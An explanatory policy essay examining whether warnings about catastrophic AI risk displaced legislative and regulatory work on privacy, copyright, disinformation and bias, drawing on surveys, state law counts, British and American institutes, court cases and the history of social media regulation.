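People who read headlines about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing it. Six of the seven estimates of the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms were also positive, although only one of those six was statistically significant after adjustment. If concern about catastrophe displaced concern about present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

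The exception is a 0.42-point fall in how much Study 2 participants thought immediate harms would matter. The fall is just short of significance at the usual 5% level after adjustment, but clearly significant without it. Study 3 did not replicate the result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but consistent with a small one. Study 3 also had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect that occurs only in Britain.

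Participants were already more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. In Study 3, they rated immediate harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests they may not have been picturing the end of humanity.

All this is good evidence against the simplest version of crowding out, in which a frightening story about extinction immediately makes people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a public debate that lasts for years, because participants saw one set of headlines, once. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they all answered in the first half of 2024, long before the executives' warnings of 2026. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern rather than laws or budgets, and participants could give every risk a high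 score, whereas a legislature has to put some bills ahead of others.

### Attention may be scarcer than worry

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have a limited capacity for concern, so worrying more about one risk makes them worry less about others. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) tested this by surveying the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and in June 2020, during the pandemic. It found little sign that their concern about climate change had diminished.

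In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested worry and attention separately. Attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but people who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about the climate. If people respond to AI risks in the same way, an experiment that measures only worry will miss most of the crowding out, which occurs in attention.

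Google searches give a rough measure of attention to AI in 2023. News coverage of existential risk surged that spring, with the open letter calling for a six-month pause and then the extinction statement. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were all higher after the surge than before it, but interest in AI as a whole was rising, which could hide some displacement of attention from these topics. After a statistical adjustment for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and an equal rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. The adjustment cannot remove every other influence, such as the timing of copyright lawsuits, so even the copyright result is only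 weak evidence of displacement.

Organisations that work on AI's present harms did not obviously lose funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these figures would not show a slower change.

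The clearest case of attention shifting comes from the British government. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported that ministers announced a taskforce in spring 2023 to build the country's AI capability and encourage adoption, renamed it in September to stress frontier risks, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Over the same months, the government disbanded its AI Council and the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the committee that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed, saying the work was still balanced even if the rhetoric had changed.

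The committee sided with Hall. But she thought skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors were losing priority, so this was not simply a case of concern about extinction displacing concern about privacy or bias. The organisers of the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 said they kept its agenda narrow because existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is sensible if those governments do deal with these problems.

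The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which ethicists criticise both the technology leaders who predict distant disasters and the reporters who invite them to. Such predictions could plausibly displace coverage of present harms, since a front page has room for only a few stories, but people can still raise both kinds of risk. At a meeting with a member of Congress in New Jersey in September 2026, Barrett heard his neighbours ask about both data centres' use of resources and the prospect of self-improving machines taking over the world.

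### Are companies steering the debate?

Bender repeated the accusation of deliberate distraction to the BBC in May 2026. The Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces her comments, in which she said AI companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

It is hard to know what executives believe, and Barrett describes two theories. The journalist Brian Merchant thinks they exaggerate their products' power in order to attract investors and customers. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks they sincerely hold strange beliefs that also relieve them of responsibility for the damage their products already do. Barrett suggests that an executive who wants AI development to slow down should start with his own company. This is a fair challenge but a poor test of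 sincerity, because a company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead.

Motive does not settle much anyway. A sincere warning can distract people, and a self-serving one can be true.

Companies and investors also use the crowding-out argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that "speculative claims of AI risk" must not help large AI businesses establish a government-protected cartel. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned that speculative and futuristic predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was giving away its AI models at the time, and rules against catastrophic misuse might have restricted that. Talk of catastrophe evidently does not suit every company, so the industry cannot have a single strategy of promoting it.

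Mulgan gives a better reason to suspect corporate influence, but his account also makes the effect of distraction harder to isolate. The other five moves he describes include lobbying in private against regulation, placing allies in key positions and threatening to withdraw investment. He reports that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and puts the industry's federal lobbying budget at more than $40 million for the first half of 2026. Lobbying on that scale could stop a privacy bill even if nobody raised the risk of extinction. Showing that distraction also matters would require cases where lawmakers dropped or weakened a measure because the debate had moved to distant risks.

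### Why not worry about both?

Price thinks the editors of Nature overlooked an elementary rule of risk management, which he calls "big bang, low bar": the acceptable probability of a failure falls as the possible damage rises, as in Gans's model. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

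Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price uses this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens humanity. So a person who wants to set existential risk aside needs much stronger evidence than one who wants to keep discussing it.

Critics can object that this rule would prohibit almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Price accepts the point in general but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument works well against anyone who wants to drop the subject altogether, but less well against someone who takes the risk seriously and asks how much attention it would take from other problems. Price concedes that time and money are finite, and says only that a joined-up approach would reduce the risk of inefficient specialisation.

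A more direct reply is that addressing either concern helps with the other. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan, argued in Time in August 2023 that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Barrett comes close to agreeing, although he distrusts the executives who talk about extinction. He thinks the way to deal with extreme dangers is to set up guardrails against present ones, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud, and that small rules now would prepare lawmakers to pass drastic rules later. Cyberattacks are probably the best example, because the skills that let an AI system break into a company's network could also let it attack a power grid.

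Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of exaggerated claims about AI, used to think that talk of catastrophe distracted people from present harms. Responding to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, he said that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the experiments measured, from competition between groups that lobby for different laws. He thought the competition had not done the damage he expected either, because campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

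Some campaigners who fear extinction now want to talk about it less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make them most likely to take political action. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

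Unlike the rating scales in the Zurich experiments, this method forces people to choose, and they chose other concerns over extinction, which counts against the view that extinction easily overwhelms other concerns. The test also has limits. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy groups, and they measured what people found compelling, not whether anyone then signed a petition or contacted a representative. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. If they are right, a present harm did more to raise public interest in regulation than two years of warnings about extinction.

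Addressing one concern can make the other harder to address. Openly available models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder for a few companies to dominate the market, but they also make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, and nobody can recall a model after its release. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted to protect both competition and security and advised "a nuanced approach". A legislature deciding whether to restrict open models will still have to favour one aim over the other, however much attention it gives both.

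### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions whether present harms and existential risks are separate. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does serious and possibly irreversible damage.

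Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, borrows her account of the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads to whatever depends on it, and grows as other failures add to it. Eventually the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into critical infrastructure, and surveillance has eroded trust in institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, and distrust hampers every effort to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

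One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That makes a global crisis more plausible, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible, and she does not estimate how likely the scenario is. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and proposes simulations and monitoring to find early warning signs. Until those exist, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, so the theory is hard to use for setting priorities.

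If accumulative risk is real, even someone who cares only about extinction should not want a legislature to neglect disinformation or insecure devices in order to concentrate on superintelligence. But Kasirzadeh does not think the same measures would deal with both kinds of catastrophe. She recommends centralised controls for the decisive kind, similar to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For the accumulative kind, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. A government that accepted her theory would still have to divide its experts and legislative time between the two.

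## What happened to privacy, copyright and disinformation law while catastrophe rules were written?

Between 2023 and late 2026, governments had to divide their time between present harms and catastrophic risks from AI. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The European Union imposed duties on the companies that build such models, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test them. If this work crowded out action on present harms, some measure on privacy, copyright or disinformation should have been delayed, weakened or dropped.

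A stalled privacy bill does not prove that work on catastrophe rules displaced other legislation, because privacy bills were stalling long before anyone in Congress talked about extinction. Convincing proof would start with a bill that had the votes to pass, or an office that had money and staff, and show that it lost them to work on catastrophe. The loss would have to come after that work began, and no older or stronger cause should explain it. A minister's explanation or a line in a budget would help connect the loss to that work, as would a comparison showing that places that legislated on catastrophe did less about present harms than similar places that did not.

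### Counting the laws

American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, categorizes 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the categories most relevant here. Some laws fall into more than one.

| Subject | State laws enacted, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes of all kinds | 82 |
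| – in political campaigns | 30 |
| – sexual images of adults | 29 |
| – child sexual abuse material | 26 |
| High-risk automated decisions and discrimination | 26 |
| Likeness, contracts and ownership | 17 |
| Chatbots | 10 |
| Data privacy | 5 |
| Safety of frontier models | 2 |

Other trackers find the same pattern. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills and 144 new laws in 2025, of which 67 were about deepfakes and two about frontier safety. Totals differ because trackers define an AI law differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 150 laws for the same year, including only those whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

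The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) has the count most favourable to the crowding-out view. Of the state AI bills it tracked in 2025, including those that failed, 5.4% were about AI safety and another 2.9% about frontier or foundation models, compared with 1.7% about privacy. But a count of AI bills leaves out most privacy law, which applies to all companies that hold personal data, whether or not they use AI. Some privacy rules are also in laws on other subjects, such as Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which bans companies from selling users' identifiable data.

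The number of laws is a poor measure of effort or importance. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. Only 33 of Hayden's 276 laws put specific duties on the companies that develop or deploy AI, and most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or spreads the image. A frontier bill can also take months of lobbying and negotiation and still count as one law, or as none if the governor vetoes it. Congressional hearings are also hard to interpret, because Stanford HAI has no separate category for catastrophe. From 2017 to 2025, witnesses at House hearings on AI included 60 on general governance, 49 on national security and 18 on privacy and legal questions.

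California and New York passed other AI laws in the same period as their catastrophe rules. California enacted SB 53, its frontier safety law, on 29 September 2025, and two weeks later enacted laws on companion chatbots, labelling the origin of AI-generated content, and sexual deepfakes. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter frontier bill after one of the fiercest lobbying fights in the state's recent history, but he signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto. New York passed both a frontier law and a companion chatbot law in 2025, and then added tougher restrictions on how chatbots may behave with children, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

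The states that did the most about catastrophe also did a great deal about present harms. They might have passed even more laws on present harms without the frontier bills, since California and New York have large professional legislatures that pass more laws of every kind. Smaller legislatures have less time to spare, but none of them has passed a frontier safety law.

In 2026 state lawmakers shifted their emphasis further towards present harms. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 at the same point in 2025. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots or similar products. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states. Only Illinois added a frontier safety law, bringing the total to three (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*,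 2026). California passed several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas of real people, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

The shift was due partly to lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and partly to federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that were too burdensome, but exempted child safety and data centres from the plan to override state law. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered states towards those subjects. If so, federal pressure discouraged frontier laws more than frontier laws discouraged other legislation.

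Protections against algorithmic discrimination, a present harm, did lose badly. Colorado passed a broad law against it in 2024, postponed the law in 2025 and cut it back severely in 2026, and Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such laws across the states. But when Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the law, he asked legislators to rework it because he feared it would hamper new technology. Colorado has not passed a frontier safety law that could have taken its place.

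### Privacy

The United States still has no general federal privacy law, and the dispute over one has changed little since April 2020, when the Congressional Research Service compared six proposals. Five of them gave people similar rights over their data but differed on which agency would enforce the law, whether it would override state privacy laws (preemption) and whether individuals could sue companies that broke it (a private right of action).

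Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, recalls sorting the disputed issues in 2019 by complexity and level of agreement. He called preemption and private lawsuits "endgame" issues. Legislators already had plenty of models for settling them, but choosing among those models was a political decision that would come last. He and his colleagues at the Brookings Institution proposed that federal law override most state privacy laws in return for strong protection and some right to sue.

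Congress came closest to that bargain in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, never brought it to a vote of the full House because leaders in her state objected to losing parts of their own privacy law. The bill had stalled before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and before any of the prominent warnings of extinction from AI.

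A second attempt failed in 2024. Some Republicans opposed the bill's ban on discriminatory uses of data, and when its Republican sponsor removed the ban, Democrats and civil rights groups withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz objected to private lawsuits, and word spread that the Republican leadership would not take the bill up anyway.

The third attempt, the SECURE Data Act, appeared in April 2026. House Republicans wrote this one without Democrats. It would replace the states' general privacy laws. The first draft gave individuals no right to sue, according to IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the bill protected corporations' profits. Kerry thinks the two sides are further apart than in 2020.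 More states now have privacy laws, so more members of Congress have something to lose from preemption.

Some evidence suggests that AI took up time that Congress could have spent on privacy. Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) reported in September 2026 that experts blamed the midterm elections and other congressional priorities for the privacy bill's poor prospects. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that lawmakers were floating proposals that same month because they feared that developers could lose control of frontier models. But the privacy bill had lacked Democratic support since April. The safety bills did not advance either, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

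Congress has trouble regulating technology companies on any subject. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has also stalled repeatedly. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, told ABC News, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If technology bills are not advancing, it matters much less which ones Congress puts first.

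The states offer a better test because they do pass privacy laws. Five had comprehensive ones at the end of 2022, and fourteen more passed them in 2023 and 2024, when warnings of extinction were first getting wide coverage. None did in 2025, when California and New York passed the first two frontier laws, but those laws probably didn't cause the lull. California already had a privacy law, and New York's legislators had been failing to agree on one since 2019. The other states without privacy laws had no frontier law to distract them, although they may have been busy with deepfakes and other AI bills. The lull was also short. By June 2026, supporters of the SECURE Data Act were counting 22 states with privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

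### Copyright

AI companies train their models on text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and the main legal question is whether they need permission. Copyright barely features in the state counts because it is a federal matter in the United States. The federal government has mostly left the question to the courts. In its legislative proposals of March 2026, the White House took the view that training on copyrighted works is lawful, but it accepted that others disagree and recommended letting judges decide. But in September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times, as Lau and colleagues report.

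The largest result so far is the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was "fair use", an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend that ruling to the millions of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library. Facing a trial over those copies, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

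The authors' win was limited, because the payment was for piracy and a company that buys and scans its books could rely on the other half of Alsup's ruling. But that ruling does not bind other judges. Two days after it, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favour of Meta, but only because the authors had made the wrong arguments. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because large numbers of machine-written books could ruin the market for human ones.

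Concern about catastrophe had little to do with the delays or the outcome. Judges keep hearing copyright cases while a legislature debates frontier models, and the authors who sued got a settlement about 13 months later. Congress has avoided choosing between two powerful industries, which would be awkward even without any talk of superintelligence.

Britain has had the same conflict in Parliament. In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and newspapers objected strongly, and only about 3% of respondents to the consultation's online survey supported the plan. The film-maker Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, tried to amend a bill on an unrelated subject, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, to make developers disclose which works they had used. The Lords backed her repeatedly, but the Commons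 removed her amendments each time.

The bill became law in June 2025 without the disclosure duty. Ministers agreed only to publish an economic assessment and a report within nine months. When the report appeared in March 2026, the government no longer supported its opt-out plan but proposed no law to replace it. The harm was already occurring and had been before Parliament for more than a year, but the law on it had not changed.

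Work on frontier safety does not explain this failure. If anything, copyright delayed the safety bill. When Labour took office in 2024, it promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed these rules by at least another year to write a broader bill that also covered copyright.

In the EU, work on catastrophic risk seems to have helped with copyright. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained neither copyright duties for AI developers nor rules for the most powerful general models. Legislators added both after ChatGPT appeared, and put them in the same chapter. Every company that offers a general-purpose model must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Companies whose models pose "systemic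 risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce the risk of serious harm.

Both sets of duties began to apply in August 2025. The EU later postponed the part of the act that covers high-risk uses such as hiring, which delayed protections against discrimination but not the frontier safety duties. The copyright duties, which also address a present harm, kept their original date. Still, a few days before the duties began, 38 creative-industry organisations condemned the EU's implementation as too favourable to developers, according to Stanford HAI's timeline.

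### Disinformation and faked images

Legislatures moved fastest on disinformation. Only five American states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024, and 15 more introduced similar measures that year, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Most of these laws allow AI-generated content in political advertisements if the sponsor discloses it, or forbid it only close to an election. Minnesota's law is harsher. A candidate whose campaign breaks it can lose the nomination or the office.

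Court rulings have weakened these laws more than anything else has. In 2024 California banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a fake Kamala Harris voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the ban within weeks, and in August 2025 he struck the ban down for violating the First Amendment. He also rejected the duties on platforms, because a 1996 federal law shields websites from liability for what their users post. Both obstacles long predate the debate over AI, and more time in the legislature would not have removed them.

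The federal government also cut back its own work on disinformation. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign influence campaigns, and accused the office's predecessor of censoring Americans. The people who closed the office had been making that complaint for years, so it would be wrong to blame the closure on a shift towards catastrophic risk, even though attention to frontier AI was growing at the same time.

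Congress acted much more decisively on faked sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Only two members of the House voted against the act. Congress had passed no law on frontier safety by the autumn of 2026, so its best-known AI law of the period deals with a harm that was already happening. It passed partly because the victims were easy to identify and almost nobody wanted to defend the conduct, neither of which is true of privacy or copyright.

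States passed their first election-deepfake laws when the harm was mostly a prediction, and the 2024 elections did not bear it out. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the known cases it examined were not meant to deceive anyone, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta likewise reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections, though Meta has an interest in a low figure and fact-checkers can only count the fakes they catch.

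That makes the first election-deepfake laws look like responses to a false alarm, at least for 2024. One round of elections does not settle the matter, because the tools keep improving and campaigns are still learning to use them. Legislators also wanted to prevent voters from being deceived, and a count of known fakes does not measure how many were.

### Budgets, staff and Britain's renamed institute

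A government can move money and expert staff without a vote, so they are easier to displace than legislation. Funding for frontier safety was large for AI research but fairly ordinary for a regulator. Britain's AI safety institute began as a taskforce with £100 million in 2023 and later received about £66 million a year. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, raises a similar amount each year and employs around 1,000 people. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had more than 450 people working on online safety by 2024.

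In the United States, by contrast, the agency that polices privacy received far more money than the AI safety body. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American AI Safety Institute in 2024 and gave about $426 million to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission has many other duties, but 3 percent of its budget would exceed the institute's.

In Britain, taxpayers fund the AI institute, while the Information Commissioner relies mainly on fees from organisations that hold personal data, and Ofcom on fees from the industries it regulates. Closing the institute would therefore not have paid for more privacy investigators unless ministers had changed how they fund the regulators. A shortage of staff is a more plausible constraint, because few people both understand frontier models and want to work for a government. But nobody seems to have shown that the institute recruited its researchers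 from privacy or media regulators.

The strongest evidence that concern about catastrophic risks displaced work on present harms comes from Britain's AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that ministers had dropped bias as a subject of the security institute's work.

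The timing suggests a different cause. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and accused Europeans of censorship. In January President Trump had ordered that American AI should be free from "ideological bias". Britain wanted a trade agreement with his administration and investment from American technology companies, and work on bias and speech had become a political liability in Washington. In June 2025 the Commerce Department similarly removed "safety" from the American institute's name and added "innovation", a change that a focus on extinction would not explain.

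The British institute also kept some work on present harms. On the day it was renamed, it gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. Some of its researchers later published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies of AI and political persuasion, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. The techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

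None of these cases meets the standard of proof for displacement. The British remit comes closest, because there was a definite loss and officials mentioned more serious risks when explaining it. But a political cause fits the timing better, the loss was partial, and there is no sign that money once meant for bias went to preventing human extinction. Internal documents could change that judgement. The crowding-out argument is also usually about privacy, copyright and disinformation rather than bias, and the evidence of displacement is weaker still for those three. A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed, such as a committee holding one fewer hearing on data brokers because it was busy with superintelligence.

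### Regulatory debt

The lack of older laws may damage frontier rules more than frontier rules damage other legislation. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other purposes and industries to new technologies instead of passing suitable ones. They borrow the idea from software, where programmers who take shortcuts to meet a deadline build up "technical debt" that every later feature has to work around.

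They think this matters for AI because the technology depends on markets that Congress never properly regulated. Developers train models on data from social media and data brokers, run them on the cloud services of a few large companies, and reach customers through search engines and app stores. A law that covers only the builders of frontier models would not address any of this. They write that such laws "may be necessary today" but would be "wholly incomplete" as an answer to surveillance and concentrated market power.

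Their best example of a shortcut is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The government acted quickly, but outsiders could not easily tell what standard it had applied or whether it would apply the same one to the next company.

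Ramzanali and Lenhart also examine a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body to oversee frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers police one another. FINRA enforces securities statutes that Congress began passing in the 1930s, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Critics consider FINRA weak even with that support. An AI version would lack a comparable statute or agency, so it could enforce little beyond what its members had agreed to.

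This is a convincing argument that self-regulation needs a legal foundation, but a less convincing one that the foundation has to include privacy and competition. Congress could require safety tests and have an agency check them without deciding who may sell browsing histories. Auditors can look for dangerous biological knowledge in a model without a privacy law, even if such a law would be valuable for other reasons.

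The argument is strongest where a general law lets an authority act before anyone has written a specific one. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It relied on the EU's general privacy law, in force since 2018. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after giving users more information and control. American federal regulators had no equivalent statute. Whether or not the order was wise, the older law removed most of the delay between noticing a problem and acting on it.

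Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. That would deal with the older problems most thoroughly, but it would also combine frontier safety with the disputes that have defeated every federal privacy bill so far. Supporters of a narrow testing law would then also need agreement on preemption and private lawsuits. Ramzanali and Lenhart ask that any new AI law begin to deal with the older problems, but they do not ask for frontier rules to wait until those problems are settled. Congress could start with a limited measure, such as rules for data brokers, and leave the new agency for later.

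## Were lawmakers too slow on social media, and what did the delay cost?

Social media is the standard example of a technology that lawmakers left alone for too long. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, used it in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* on 13 September 2026, after a week of warnings from AI executives. Schiff (2026) wrote that the past decade had shown what happens when Congress does nothing and technology companies regulate themselves, and added, "We failed on social media (and still are)."

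Schiff blames inaction in general, while other writers explain how delay causes harm. Evins (2025), who worked on government relations at Twitter and Meta, argues in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution* that delay let the platforms become entrenched. He says they were "too big, too embedded, too essential" by the time governments tried to regulate them.

Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, focuses more on evidence. He co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, when companies were beginning to let outside researchers study their data. American law did not guarantee that access, so the companies could withdraw it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands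 of dollars a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Belli adds that the countries that passed strong privacy laws did so long after the companies had built their businesses on personal data.

Parents and doctors mostly point to harm to children as the cost of the delay. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics, told the Associated Press that society "had it all backwards" by releasing a product to a whole population and checking for harm afterwards (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*).

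Passing a law late makes people worse off only if the harm was real and an earlier law would have reduced it. People who cite social media as an example of lawmakers acting too slowly usually argue that it caused harm, but assume that an earlier law would have helped.

### What people knew and what legislatures did

Two American laws that govern social media were passed before it existed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) requires a site to get a parent's consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13, but only if the site is aimed at children or the operator actually knows the user's age. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking new users to type in a date of birth.

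| Date | What happened to the technology or the evidence | What lawmakers and courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Facebook starts at Harvard and then opens to anyone aged 13 or over | The US House votes to make schools and libraries block social networks, but the Senate lets the bill die |
| 2010–2012 | Instagram launches, and Facebook buys it | |
| March 2018 | Newspapers reveal that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users | The Federal Trade Commission fines Facebook $5 billion in 2019 |
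| September 2021 | Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaks Facebook's internal research | Congress holds hearings |
| October 2022 | | The EU adopts the Digital Services Act |
| October 2023 | | Britain passes the Online Safety Act, and more than 40 American states sue Meta |
| July 2024 | | The US Senate passes the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House never votes on it |
| November 2024 | | Australia bans under-16s from holding social media accounts, from 10 December 2025 |
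| August 2026 | | Meta settles with 48 states |

The documents Haugen leaked included a 2019 slide on which Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, and a survey like this cannot prove that Instagram was the cause. Still, for about two years the company had evidence that parents and legislators could not see. A right of access for researchers might have shortened that delay, and the Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers in the EU such a right. The act also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems and offer a feed that is not based on profiling.

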